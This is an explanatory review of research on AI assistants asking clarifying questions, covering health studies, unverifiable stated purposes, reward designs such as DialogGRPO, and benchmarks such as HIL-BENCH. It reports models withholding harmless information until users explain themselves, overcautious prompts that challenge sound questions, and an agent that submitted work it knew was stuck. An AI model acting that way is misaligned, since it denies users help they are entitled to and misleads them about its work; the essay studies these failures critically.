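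*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, reports four studies in which a total of 163 participants discussed their own health questions with AI. Participants valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then built an assistant that asked for context from the start. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it as more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary assistant. These ratings don't show whether people made better decisions about their health. People may also be more patient with questions about their own symptoms than with questions about an email.

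*MedRedFlag* (Sambara et al., 2026) compared models' and clinicians' answers to real health questions that start from a mistaken belief, the medical version of the XY problem. Models often failed to redirect the person even when they had detected the faulty premise, much as the customer-service agents did not state their objections.

Telling models to be more careful can make them challenge many sound questions. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions. Cautionary prompts raised accuracy to 80%, but the models also wrongly flagged false assumptions in 41% of a separate set of questions that physicians had confirmed were sound. If one patient in ten had a false belief, an assistant with those rates would challenge 45% of patients, and fewer than one in five of its challenges would be justified. The same prompts lowered scores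 on other medical tests by 10%. A neutral question such as "What has your doctor told you about this treatment?" is safer than a challenge because it does little harm if the patient is right.

### Delay, intrusion and leading questions

One of Taylor's librarians recommended being "eternally suspicious" that people haven't asked for what they really want. An assistant that took this literally would question everyone, but many requests need no discussion. Radford and Connaway's scheme for classifying library chats has a category for such requests. In their example, a visitor can't find a particular court form, and the librarian sends the link. Likewise, an assistant asked to put a date in another format should just do it.

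Even when the purpose matters, asking about it delays the answer. One of Taylor's librarians said that when a visitor needs something in 30 minutes, the deadline largely determines which questions the librarian can ask. Unless the work is long or hard to undo, an assistant can avoid most of the delay by stating the purpose it has assumed: "I've kept this to a plain notice. If the renewal is a concern, I'd say more about the cause."

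Some users will feel that their reasons are none of the assistant's business. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that library users almost always reacted well to clarifying questions. But the librarians asked closed questions in 46% of the chats and open ones in only 17%, so the finding is weaker evidence about how users react to open questions about purpose. It probably helps to ask what the result should do without asking about the user's motives. "What should the client do next?" lets a manager mention the renewal without mentioning the bonus. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant should accept that and write the best draft it can.

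Other users have thought about their purpose and want exactly what they asked for. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. Likewise, an assistant that has warned the manager about a possible penalty should write the plain notice if the manager still wants it. The *IntentRL* prompt, by contrast, instructs the agent to ask a different question if the user complains that the first is irrelevant. That may suit a research project that takes hours, but for an email it would be better to stop asking.

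The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If the assistant asks, "Is this to keep the client happy or to avoid a penalty?", a manager with another aim may pick the closer option, and one with no settled aim may adopt an option just because the assistant offered it. An open question avoids this but takes more effort to answer. One compromise is to offer a few options and invite the user to describe something else. The assistant can then restate the purpose in its own words before doing anything important, so the user can correct it. Librarians summarize visitors' requests for the same reason.

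### Purposes that nobody can verify

In the cases so far, the user has had no reason to lie about the purpose. A user may have a reason when the same information could help one person and let another do harm, as with some questions about security, drugs or dangerous materials. A user may say they are a nurse, a researcher or a worried parent, and a model that has only the conversation cannot check whether this is true.

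As with the two managers who typed identical requests, the model must treat an honest user and a dishonest one alike if they give the same explanation. Suppose a fraction *m* of the people who send a particular request and explanation are lying, a full answer is worth *B* to an honest user, and it does harm *H* when the user is lying. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

(1 − *m*) × *B* > *m* × *H*

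If 1% of the users who give an explanation are lying, a full answer is justified only when the harm a liar could do with it is less than 99 times the benefit to an honest user. The explanation hardly matters for information found in any public library, because the harm from answering is close to zero. No explanation would be enough for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Explanations matter most for requests in between, and only to the extent that honest people are more likely to give them than people who intend harm. Once people learn that a certain story gets results, those who intend harm will tell it too, and the share of liars among those who tell it will rise.

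Some developers therefore give more weight to the risk of the answer than to what the user says it is for. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-5 in 2025 under the name "safe completions". OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, which may mean general information without the details that would make harm easier. The model doesn't have to decide whether the user is telling the truth. But an honest professional who needs those details won't get them unless the developer can verify who they are outside the conversation, for instance through a hospital's login system.

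Relying on explanations can also fail honest users, who often don't give one until the model has refused. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues tested this in *Useless but Safe?* (2026), using requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. Astrobobo's automated summary, *LLMs Withhold Help When They Misread Intent, Not Lack Knowledge* (2026), reports that models met only 10.5–37.6% of users' information needs in their first reply, and 25.1–72.1% when users stated their purpose at the start.

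The researchers had removed from the scoring checklists anything that could help someone do harm, so much of what the models withheld until given a good reason was information they could have given to anyone.

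## Training models to ask

Developers can instruct a model to ask about gaps in a request, but its habits come mostly from training, and ordinary training favours answers over questions. Developers show people several replies to the same conversation and ask which is best. Often they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to produce the kind of reply that people prefer or that the reward model scores highly.

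Raters compare single replies, so they don't see what a question leads to. In the earlier calculation, asking "What should the email achieve?" saved the manager more time than writing a plain notice, but only because the right email followed. A rater who sees only the question counts the minute it takes to answer and prefers the plain notice.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models answer ambiguous questions directly. There is some evidence for it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models write the next line in real conversations between people. The models were 77.5% less likely than the people to clarify, follow up or acknowledge what the other person had said, and preference training reduced this behaviour further. The evidence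 is weaker for clarifying questions specifically. In conversations about emotional support, one model's follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16% after preference training, but its clarifying questions were below 1% before and after.

In Wu, Galley and colleagues' *CollabLLM* (2025), a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a finished program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about such choices first. A language model that judged helpfulness preferred the program. A score for correctness gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the other reply didn't contain one yet. The questions scored much higher than the program only when the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the result.

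### Judging a question by what follows

Researchers have therefore tried rewarding questions that lead to better answers. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), one model questioned another that played a person with an invented background. GPT-4, which could see the background, wrote an ideal answer to each request. The researchers simulated ten conversations per request, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the questioner on it. In simulation, the model's answers after two rounds of training were judged better than the original model's on 72% of tasks.

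Training on questions alone made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on answers it had written at the end of the best conversations. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead led it to make things up, presumably because those answers relied on facts the model hadn't learned from its questions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated groups of users who ask the same trivia question but expect different answers. They scored each clarifying question by the share of users who got their expected answer after replying to it, and each direct answer by the share of users it satisfied immediately. If the scores tied, they preferred the direct answer. Training on these scores improved the final answers of all three models they tested. When they instead chose the best questions using a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, one model clearly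 improved and the other two barely changed.

The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering agreed with people 54% of the time about which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52% if it had asked equally often but at random. The model did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly.

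CollabLLM looks further ahead by simulating several more turns during training and scoring the result, with a penalty for long conversations and a bonus for being engaging. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

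### DialogGRPO: removing details from real queries

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a training method called DialogGRPO. Over half of the 5,000 real queries it analysed lacked critical information, but models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were no better.

Rewarding a model for recovering missing details requires knowing what those details are, so the researchers built a collection called VagueBench by removing details from complete queries. From more than 100,000 real queries, they kept 4,930 that contained enough information and had language models list the goals and details in each. They then wrote two incomplete versions of each query. For example, if the original asked for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, one version would keep the bullet points and the topic but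 not say what to do with the article. The other would say only "Help me work on this article".

A simulated user knows the full query and reveals a detail only when the assistant asks about it. In one example, the user types "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue with a private room for a business dinner, at about $120 per person. If the assistant asks about something else, the user says something like "I haven't decided yet".

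Before training, the researchers build a graph of possible conversations. Each point is a set of details the assistant has learned. A strong model proposes several questions at each point, and the simulated user's answers lead to new points. Asking about the budget and then the occasion leads to the same point as asking in the opposite order. The strong model can see the hidden details when it proposes questions, but the model being trained can't.

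Each question that uncovers something earns

α × (details recovered now, up to a cap) + average of (F − λ × questions asked)

- α is the credit for each detail recovered immediately.
- F measures how well the final answer covers the user's needs without adding unsupported assumptions.
- λ is the penalty for each question.
- The average is over sampled ways the conversation could continue.

A question that uncovers nothing gets the average later value of the questions at that point, minus λ. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, and three opening questions to the diner lead to the following values.

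| Opening question | Credit now | Later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the occasion, and what's your budget?" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "Which part of Palo Alto?" | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| "Do you like sushi?" | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The average total is 0.76. Training compares each question's total with that average and teaches the model to imitate the better questions more strongly. When the researchers removed the later value, final answers covered less of what users needed. When they removed the immediate credit, the model recovered fewer details per question.

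The next table shows how often four versions of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question.

| Version | Goal vague | Goal and details missing | Query complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The trained model asked clarifying questions on over 88% of vague queries without over-asking on complete ones. Simply instructing the model to ask made it ask much more often, but it questioned complete queries about as often as incomplete ones. Simple imitation of good conversations already produced most of DialogGRPO's advantage, so collecting those conversations seems to matter more than the details of the reward.

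The final answers also improved. The coverage score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on queries missing both goals and details, and from 0.49 to 0.64 on queries where only the goal was vague. The second gain may have little to do with asking, because the score rose by about as much, from 0.58 to 0.74, on complete queries, where the model rarely asked anything. Training apparently also taught the model to make better use of details it had already received.

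The habit of asking transferred only partly to other kinds of requests. On AmbigQA, the set of trivia questions that includes "Who played Annie?", the trained model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%. A version based on Gemma 3 reached 34%.

If half of the queries an assistant received were incomplete and it asked at the rates in the table, it would respond to nearly half of all queries with a question. Whether people would want this depends on how much the missing details matter. Two people checked 100 of the vague queries and agreed that almost all warranted a question. But they saw each query next to its complete version, which makes any omission look important.

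### Pranav M R and colleagues: a reward for recovered details

Pranav M R and colleagues published a related experiment in October 2026. They wanted to train a model to ask the questions with the highest value of information. They chose image generation because a detailed description of a photograph is a complete record of what the user wants.

A language model split each description into at least 20 separate details. The researchers then removed between one and 15 of them, a step they call redaction, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who could see the full description, then wrote the instructions for the image.

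Some simulated users answered every question, and others could lose patience. If B is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask, the chance that an impatient user stops after b answers or fewer is

(b / B)^1.5

With a limit of eight questions, 35% of these users stop after four or fewer. The assistant doesn't know when this will happen.

The reward is the share of the hidden details that reaches the final instructions:

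u = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums cover only the hidden details, so details in the original request don't count. Here wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if another model finds that detail in the instructions and 0 if it doesn't.

One photograph, of a yellow caution sign, has eight hidden details whose weights add up to 5.4. If the assistant learns that the sign shows a horse and buggy (0.9), that they face right (0.7) and that the sky is blue (0.7), its weighted reward is 2.3 / 5.4, or 0.43. If it learns instead that the sign is weathered (0.6), that there is a tree (0.5) and that two birds are sitting apart (0.6), the reward is 1.7 / 5.4, or 0.31.

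In training, however, Pranav M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, so both conversations would score 3/8, or 0.375. They compared each conversation's score with the average for 32 conversations about the same request. If that average were 0.25, training would make the model more likely to ask the questions in either conversation.

When simulated users were patient and the models could ask one question per hidden detail, the original model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When the models couldn't ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing.

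Training with impatient users didn't help, even when the assistant later faced impatient users. The assistant trained this way recovered 66% of the details from them, compared with 69% for the one trained with patient users. Because the details were weighted equally, the limit on patience did little to encourage the model to ask its most important questions first.

### The study with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. Each of the 76 participants completed six sessions, for a total of 456. In every session, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the sessions used the trained assistant and half used the original.

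| Average per session | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better matches with fewer questions and in less time, although they read and wrote more words. The similarity score is hard to interpret, because it comes from a model that compares images, and nobody measured whether participants were happier with the result. The comparison is still good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people more useful questions.

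The study offers less evidence about when an assistant should ask, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them. In simulations where the trained models chose when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, while the manager has nothing like it to consult about a smaller first release.

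### Rewarding a change in belief

A paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 rewards questions for information gain. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to help customer-service agents. After the agent uses a tool, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

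R = (1 / L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

The reward measures how much the question Q and the answer A raise the probability the model assigns to the customer's true goal. G is a written statement of that goal, L is the length of G in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and x is the conversation so far.

Suppose the manager's goal is to avoid a penalty, and the assistant initially considers that goal 30% likely. If the answer to a question confirms the goal, the probability rises to 100%, a gain of 1.74 bits before dividing by L. A question about tone leaves the probability at 30% and earns nothing. An answer that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward, while not asking earns zero, so the model has a reason not to ask when the answer is likely to mislead it.

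This differs from the information gain in *CLAIM*, where Yang and colleagues choose the question that most reduces the disagreement among several models' answers. That calculation doesn't require the true goal, so an assistant can use it with a real user. But an exchange that makes all the models agree on the wrong answer still gets full credit. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem, though only in training, where they know the goal.

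Deng and colleagues' reward needs no list of details and no judge, unlike the recovered-details reward. But it measures what the model infers after the answer, whereas Pranav M R and colleagues check whether the answer is reflected in the finished work. Neither reward, as used in training, accounts for how serious a mistake would be. For example, if the manager's goal is written as "a friendly email that avoids the penalty", Deng and colleagues' reward also counts a question that uncovers "friendly".

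On average across five agents, the trained model raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. The gain was small partly because the test left little room for improvement. One agent completed 15.4% of the tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18% when the researchers gave it the full goal at the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it more.

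Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. This worked equally well on the retail tasks, which resembled the training data. On airline tasks, success fell to 8%, below the 14% the agent managed with no questions, though with only 50 airline tasks, the difference is about three tasks. Rewarding a question for how it looks can also favor questions whose answers don't matter. The judge in *SpeakRL* (2025), for example, checks whether a question is relevant, clear, specific and constructive. "Would you like a formal or a friendly tone?" meets all four criteria, even if the manager would happily send either version.

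### Simulated users who answer too well

All these methods depend on simulated users, and a model can learn to exploit them. If a simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", training does not push the model to ask better questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a simulated user that gives information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

Pranav M R and colleagues checked their own simulated user for this problem. The assistant hadn't asked about only 1% of the details it revealed. But 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained two or more hidden details, although it was told to give one at a time. The assistant usually named a topic and let the user fill in the details. That may be a sensible way to question people too, and it is consistent with the longer questions and answers in the human study.

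Other simulated users know things that real ones wouldn't. Zhang, Knox and Choi's simulated users know the answer to the trivia question they are asking. Clarification improved the models' answers even to unambiguous questions with only one correct answer. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help generally. They removed replies that contained the answer, but some of the gain probably came from hints that a real person couldn't have given.

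An assistant trained only on reliable answers also has no reason to check the contract when a real manager, asked about a penalty, says "I don't think so". A simulated manager would have the wish for a smaller release on a list and state it when asked the right question, so the assistant would never train with a user who discovers that wish only after seeing a draft. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that VagueBench leaves out preferences that emerge or change during a conversation, and they expect its results to be an upper bound on what an assistant would achieve with real people.

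### Too many questions, or questions about the wrong details

A reward for useful questions can easily produce a model that always asks. Researchers have tried several remedies, including penalizing long conversations, favoring a direct answer when it scores the same as a question, and giving zero reward for staying silent. Each remedy assumes a value for the user's attention, which may be wrong for a particular user. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting how often a model asks to suit its application.

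Extra questions can also reduce task success. When Deng and colleagues forced agents to ask more questions per task, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to the added conversation distracting the agent. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that models that often identify the right intent don't always have a good policy for asking. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, had a high success rate but lost reward because its conversations were long.

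Counting details equally can reward an assistant for asking about the less important ones. Suppose the manager's request leaves out the penalty clause and the preferred length, tone and greeting. An assistant that asks about the last three recovers 75% of the hidden details, and one that asks only about the clause recovers 25%. If each detail is instead weighted by the time lost when the email gets it wrong, say 60 minutes for the clause and one minute for each of the others, the first assistant's score falls to 3/63, or 5%, and the second's rises to 95%.

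Pranav M R and colleagues found that adding importance weights would have made almost no difference to their results. But a language model chose those weights, and in the caution-sign example they ranged only from 0.5 to 0.9. In office work, one missing fact can matter far more than all the others together, so a developer would need weights based on the actual consequences of mistakes.

The developer would also need to include company records in the training. In VagueBench and the image experiment, asking the user is the only way to learn a hidden detail. An assistant trained that way could learn to ask the manager about the penalty clause instead of opening the contract.

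## Testing whether an assistant found the intended task

Suppose a developer tests an email assistant on 100 requests from managers with delayed releases, and 45 of the emails are right. The developer can't tell from that score what to fix. The assistant may have understood what 50 of the managers wanted and written 90% of their emails well, so perfect writing would raise the score only to 50. Or it may have understood what 90 of them wanted and written half of their emails badly.

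Most tests can't distinguish between an assistant that misunderstood the task and one that understood it but did it poorly. Almost all failures come from poor execution when every prompt is complete. If the prompts are incomplete and the test scores only the finished work, an assistant that makes a lucky guess gets the same score as one that asks a good clarifying question.

### Finding one task among fifteen

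Dai and colleagues test whether an assistant understands a task without having it do the work. They take a complete task, such as buying a particular toy excavator, and add 14 similar ones. For shopping, the alternatives are other products from an Amazon search. For professional work and coding, a language model writes them by changing details of the original, such as the size of a deposit in a property deal.

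A simulated user then opens with a vague request like "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to this user for up to 15 turns, and the user's wishes become more definite as they talk. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation into a separate session and have the assistant rank all 15 candidates there. This keeps the list out of the conversation, so the assistant can't read it to the user. The assistant succeeds if it ranks the right task first when it decides to start work.

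Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time. On the vaguest requests, 14 models averaged 22% in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. Qwen3.5-35B did best in shopping with 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in professional work with 40% and in coding with 61%.

Skill at the work doesn't explain all of these differences. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% at ranking products when the request was clear, but they found the intended product between 8% and 54% of the time. Longer conversations didn't guarantee success. In shopping, GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns and was right 13% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B had much longer conversations and was right 16% of the time.

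These numbers probably understate what current assistants can do. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and stronger models have since come out. The scoring is also strict, because a real parent might be happy with several of the 15 toys.

### Confidence and correctness

A wrong first choice does less harm if the assistant is uncertain about it. For five of the models, Dai and colleagues could read the probability assigned to each candidate, and they used the entropy of those probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty. The first choice can be right or wrong, and the model can be certain or uncertain about it, which gives four possible outcomes.

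| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right task ranked first | Confidently correct | Lucky |
| Wrong task ranked first | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |

An assistant can ask a question or write a hedged reply if it recognizes that it is unsure what the user wants. But it has no reason to ask if it is confident in a wrong guess, like the earlier assistant that was 95% sure the user wanted a plain notice.

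Training changed confidence more than it changed accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success in shopping from 15% to 24%, while the share of conversations in which it ended up confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%. The researchers set the confidence threshold at the median, so about half of all conversations count as confident by definition. The four outcomes are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for determining whether models in general are overconfident.

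### The comparison with people

People found the right task 48% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable to the models' 22–32% because the people had an easier test. Fifty people each had one conversation about one of five products, and the simulated users they talked to opened with much more specific requests. On the same five products, the median model was right about 25% of the time, and the best model, GLM-5.1, was right 37% of the time. The gap between people and GLM-5.1 could be due to chance.

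The test also used only five products. Most models found the dog treats nearly every time, and only one model ever found the travel mug. People scored lower than every model on another measure, which gives partial credit for ranking the right product near the top and deducts a little for each turn. They may have taken less care over the rest of the ranking once they had picked a favourite.

In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers gave models the transcripts of the people's conversations. The median model's success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people who had asked the questions. The models could work out the task from a good conversation but didn't produce such conversations themselves.

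### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

When an agent also has to do the work, a test needs to show where the process failed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three steps: detecting that something is missing, asking about it, and using the answer. It uses the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and the shortened versions mentioned earlier. Agents received the full report, the shortened one, or the shortened one with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

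To test whether agents could detect missing information, the researchers gave them either a full or a short report and let them decide whether to ask questions. Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time when told it could ask if something was unclear, and 89% when told that asking was critical to success. The stronger wording didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

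Agents also differed in what they asked. Llama 3.1 asked general questions, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", and got the least information. Qwen 3 Coder got slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4, but asked six questions on average, compared with Claude's four. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

Even when the researchers required every agent to ask questions, none did as well as it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-report performance, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, was told, and then searched the code for them anyway.

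Comparing each agent's score with its own score when given the full report helps show how well it used the answers to its questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 learned almost exactly the same amount from their questions, but Sonnet solved 40% of the problems and Haiku 27%. Haiku also solved fewer problems with the full report, and both models reached about 80% of their own full-report scores, so the difference is mostly in programming skill.

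### Gaps that appear during the work

The short reports in *Ambig-SWE* look incomplete from the start, but many gaps in real work appear only after someone starts the task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps of this later-appearing kind. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others can be read in several ways or contain contradictory instructions. Agents can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a missing fact only if the question is about one of the planned gaps.

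On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description. A test in which a model sees only the prompt and has to identify what is missing would therefore overlook most gaps of this kind, which include the manager's penalty clause.

The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing facts supplied and then when it had to decide for itself when to ask.

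| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Software, all facts | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

The falls are so steep partly because an agent must fill every gap to complete a task. For example, an agent that fills each of four gaps 62% of the time, independently of the others, would fill all four in only 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 38% of the time.

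Elfeki and colleagues also score the questions themselves. Precision (P) is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps it asks about. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 score of 14.5%. This stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. But the formula gives a wasted question the same weight however much harm a missed gap would do. For an email that could trigger a penalty, a developer should care much more about recall than precision. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models (28%) but completed the most tasks.

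When the GPT models failed, they rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. A developer who saw only the finished work couldn't tell these failures apart, although they would need different remedies.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Asking questions spreads the task over several messages, and models perform worse this way even when the user eventually supplies everything. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once.

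Splitting the instructions did little to lower performance by itself. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance. When the pieces arrived over the course of a conversation, the models' best results were only about 16% lower than with full instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that answer after the user had contradicted it.

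Newer models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in September 2026, scoring models from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions, so a ranking based on complete prompts doesn't show which model handles conversation best. Comparing these losses with the 39% doesn't show how much models have improved since the first study, because the 39% is a relative drop that credits a model with its best attempt, while these losses are in points and count only the final answer.

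The researchers also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had them write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores for calling other programs rose by 22 points, but scores for writing code fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. Deleting everything the assistant has said is not a safe fix for all tasks.

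Letting a model search for information doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that search improved answers to questions that combine several facts, but models still did worse when the question arrived in pieces. Training seems more promising. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on instructions given in pieces from 45% to 72%.

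A user can ask the assistant to collect all the requirements into one instruction, then paste that instruction into a new conversation. An email assistant could do this itself after its last question and draft the email from the summary.

### Vague, contradictory and mistaken replies

The simulated users described so far give clear and truthful answers. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds users who are vague, go off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to say more. After each kind of reply, ten models had to choose between asking again and answering. The table shows how often four of them chose correctly.

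| User's reply | Correct choice | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 48.7% | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| Vague | Ask again | 81.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| Off the subject | Ask again | 89.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 82.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 69.9% | 83.7% | 93.7% | 38.8% |
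| Refusal | Answer | 40.7% | 14.5% | 35.6% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations get longer. The table supports this for Qwen2.5-7B but suggests the opposite for the larger models, which often kept asking after the user had answered precisely or refused. An assistant that always asked again would be right in four of the six cases, or 67% on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 72%.

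The test bases the correct choice on the type of user, so asking another question after a precise reply counts as a mistake even if a different detail is still missing. It also omits the third option of checking a doubtful answer against a record such as the contract.

### Why judges disagree about incomplete requests

When a request is incomplete, the person judging the answer has to guess what the user wanted, just as the assistant did. If two judges see only the manager's sentence, one may prefer a short, plain notice and the other a longer reply that warns about penalties, because each imagines a different manager.

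In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test models. They classed 18% as missing essential information and 19% as matters of opinion. One example is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer praising coffee's antioxidants would be a poor one for somebody with high blood pressure. For 1,881 queries that needed context, they had models write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Judges then compared two models' answers with or without this context.

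Giving judges the context raised agreement by about 3–10 percentage points among language models and 3–5 points among people. Judges cited style less often and paid more attention to whether the answer met the user's needs. In some comparisons, the winner changed. A model that writes more pleasing answers when no user is specified may be worse at adapting to a particular person.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are better, since judges who use the same checklist will agree more whether or not the checklist is right. Models also invented the context, and people considered about three quarters of the follow-up questions important. A developer with real cases can avoid relying on invented context by giving judges the facts that mattered to the actual user.

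Context can also show which users an assistant's default answers suit. Malaviya and colleagues had models answer without any context, then had judges compare the answers with a particular user in mind. They found signs that the default answers fit Western, high-income and younger or middle-aged users better than others. People and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this, so the finding is tentative. The same method would work for the email. Judging one plain notice separately for each kind of manager would show that it fails those with a penalty clause, which an average score can hide.

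### Tests with real people

A much larger gap appeared when real people used the assistants. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of patients with everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

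When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one of the conditions that four doctors had listed as relevant in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the participants using the models at choosing the level of care, and better at naming conditions.

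The transcripts show two points where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people hadn't told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. People also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer after a model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

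Tests that stop once the assistant identifies the task can't detect this second loss. For example, the email assistant might find the penalty clause and put a clear warning above the draft, but the manager might still copy the draft without reading the warning.

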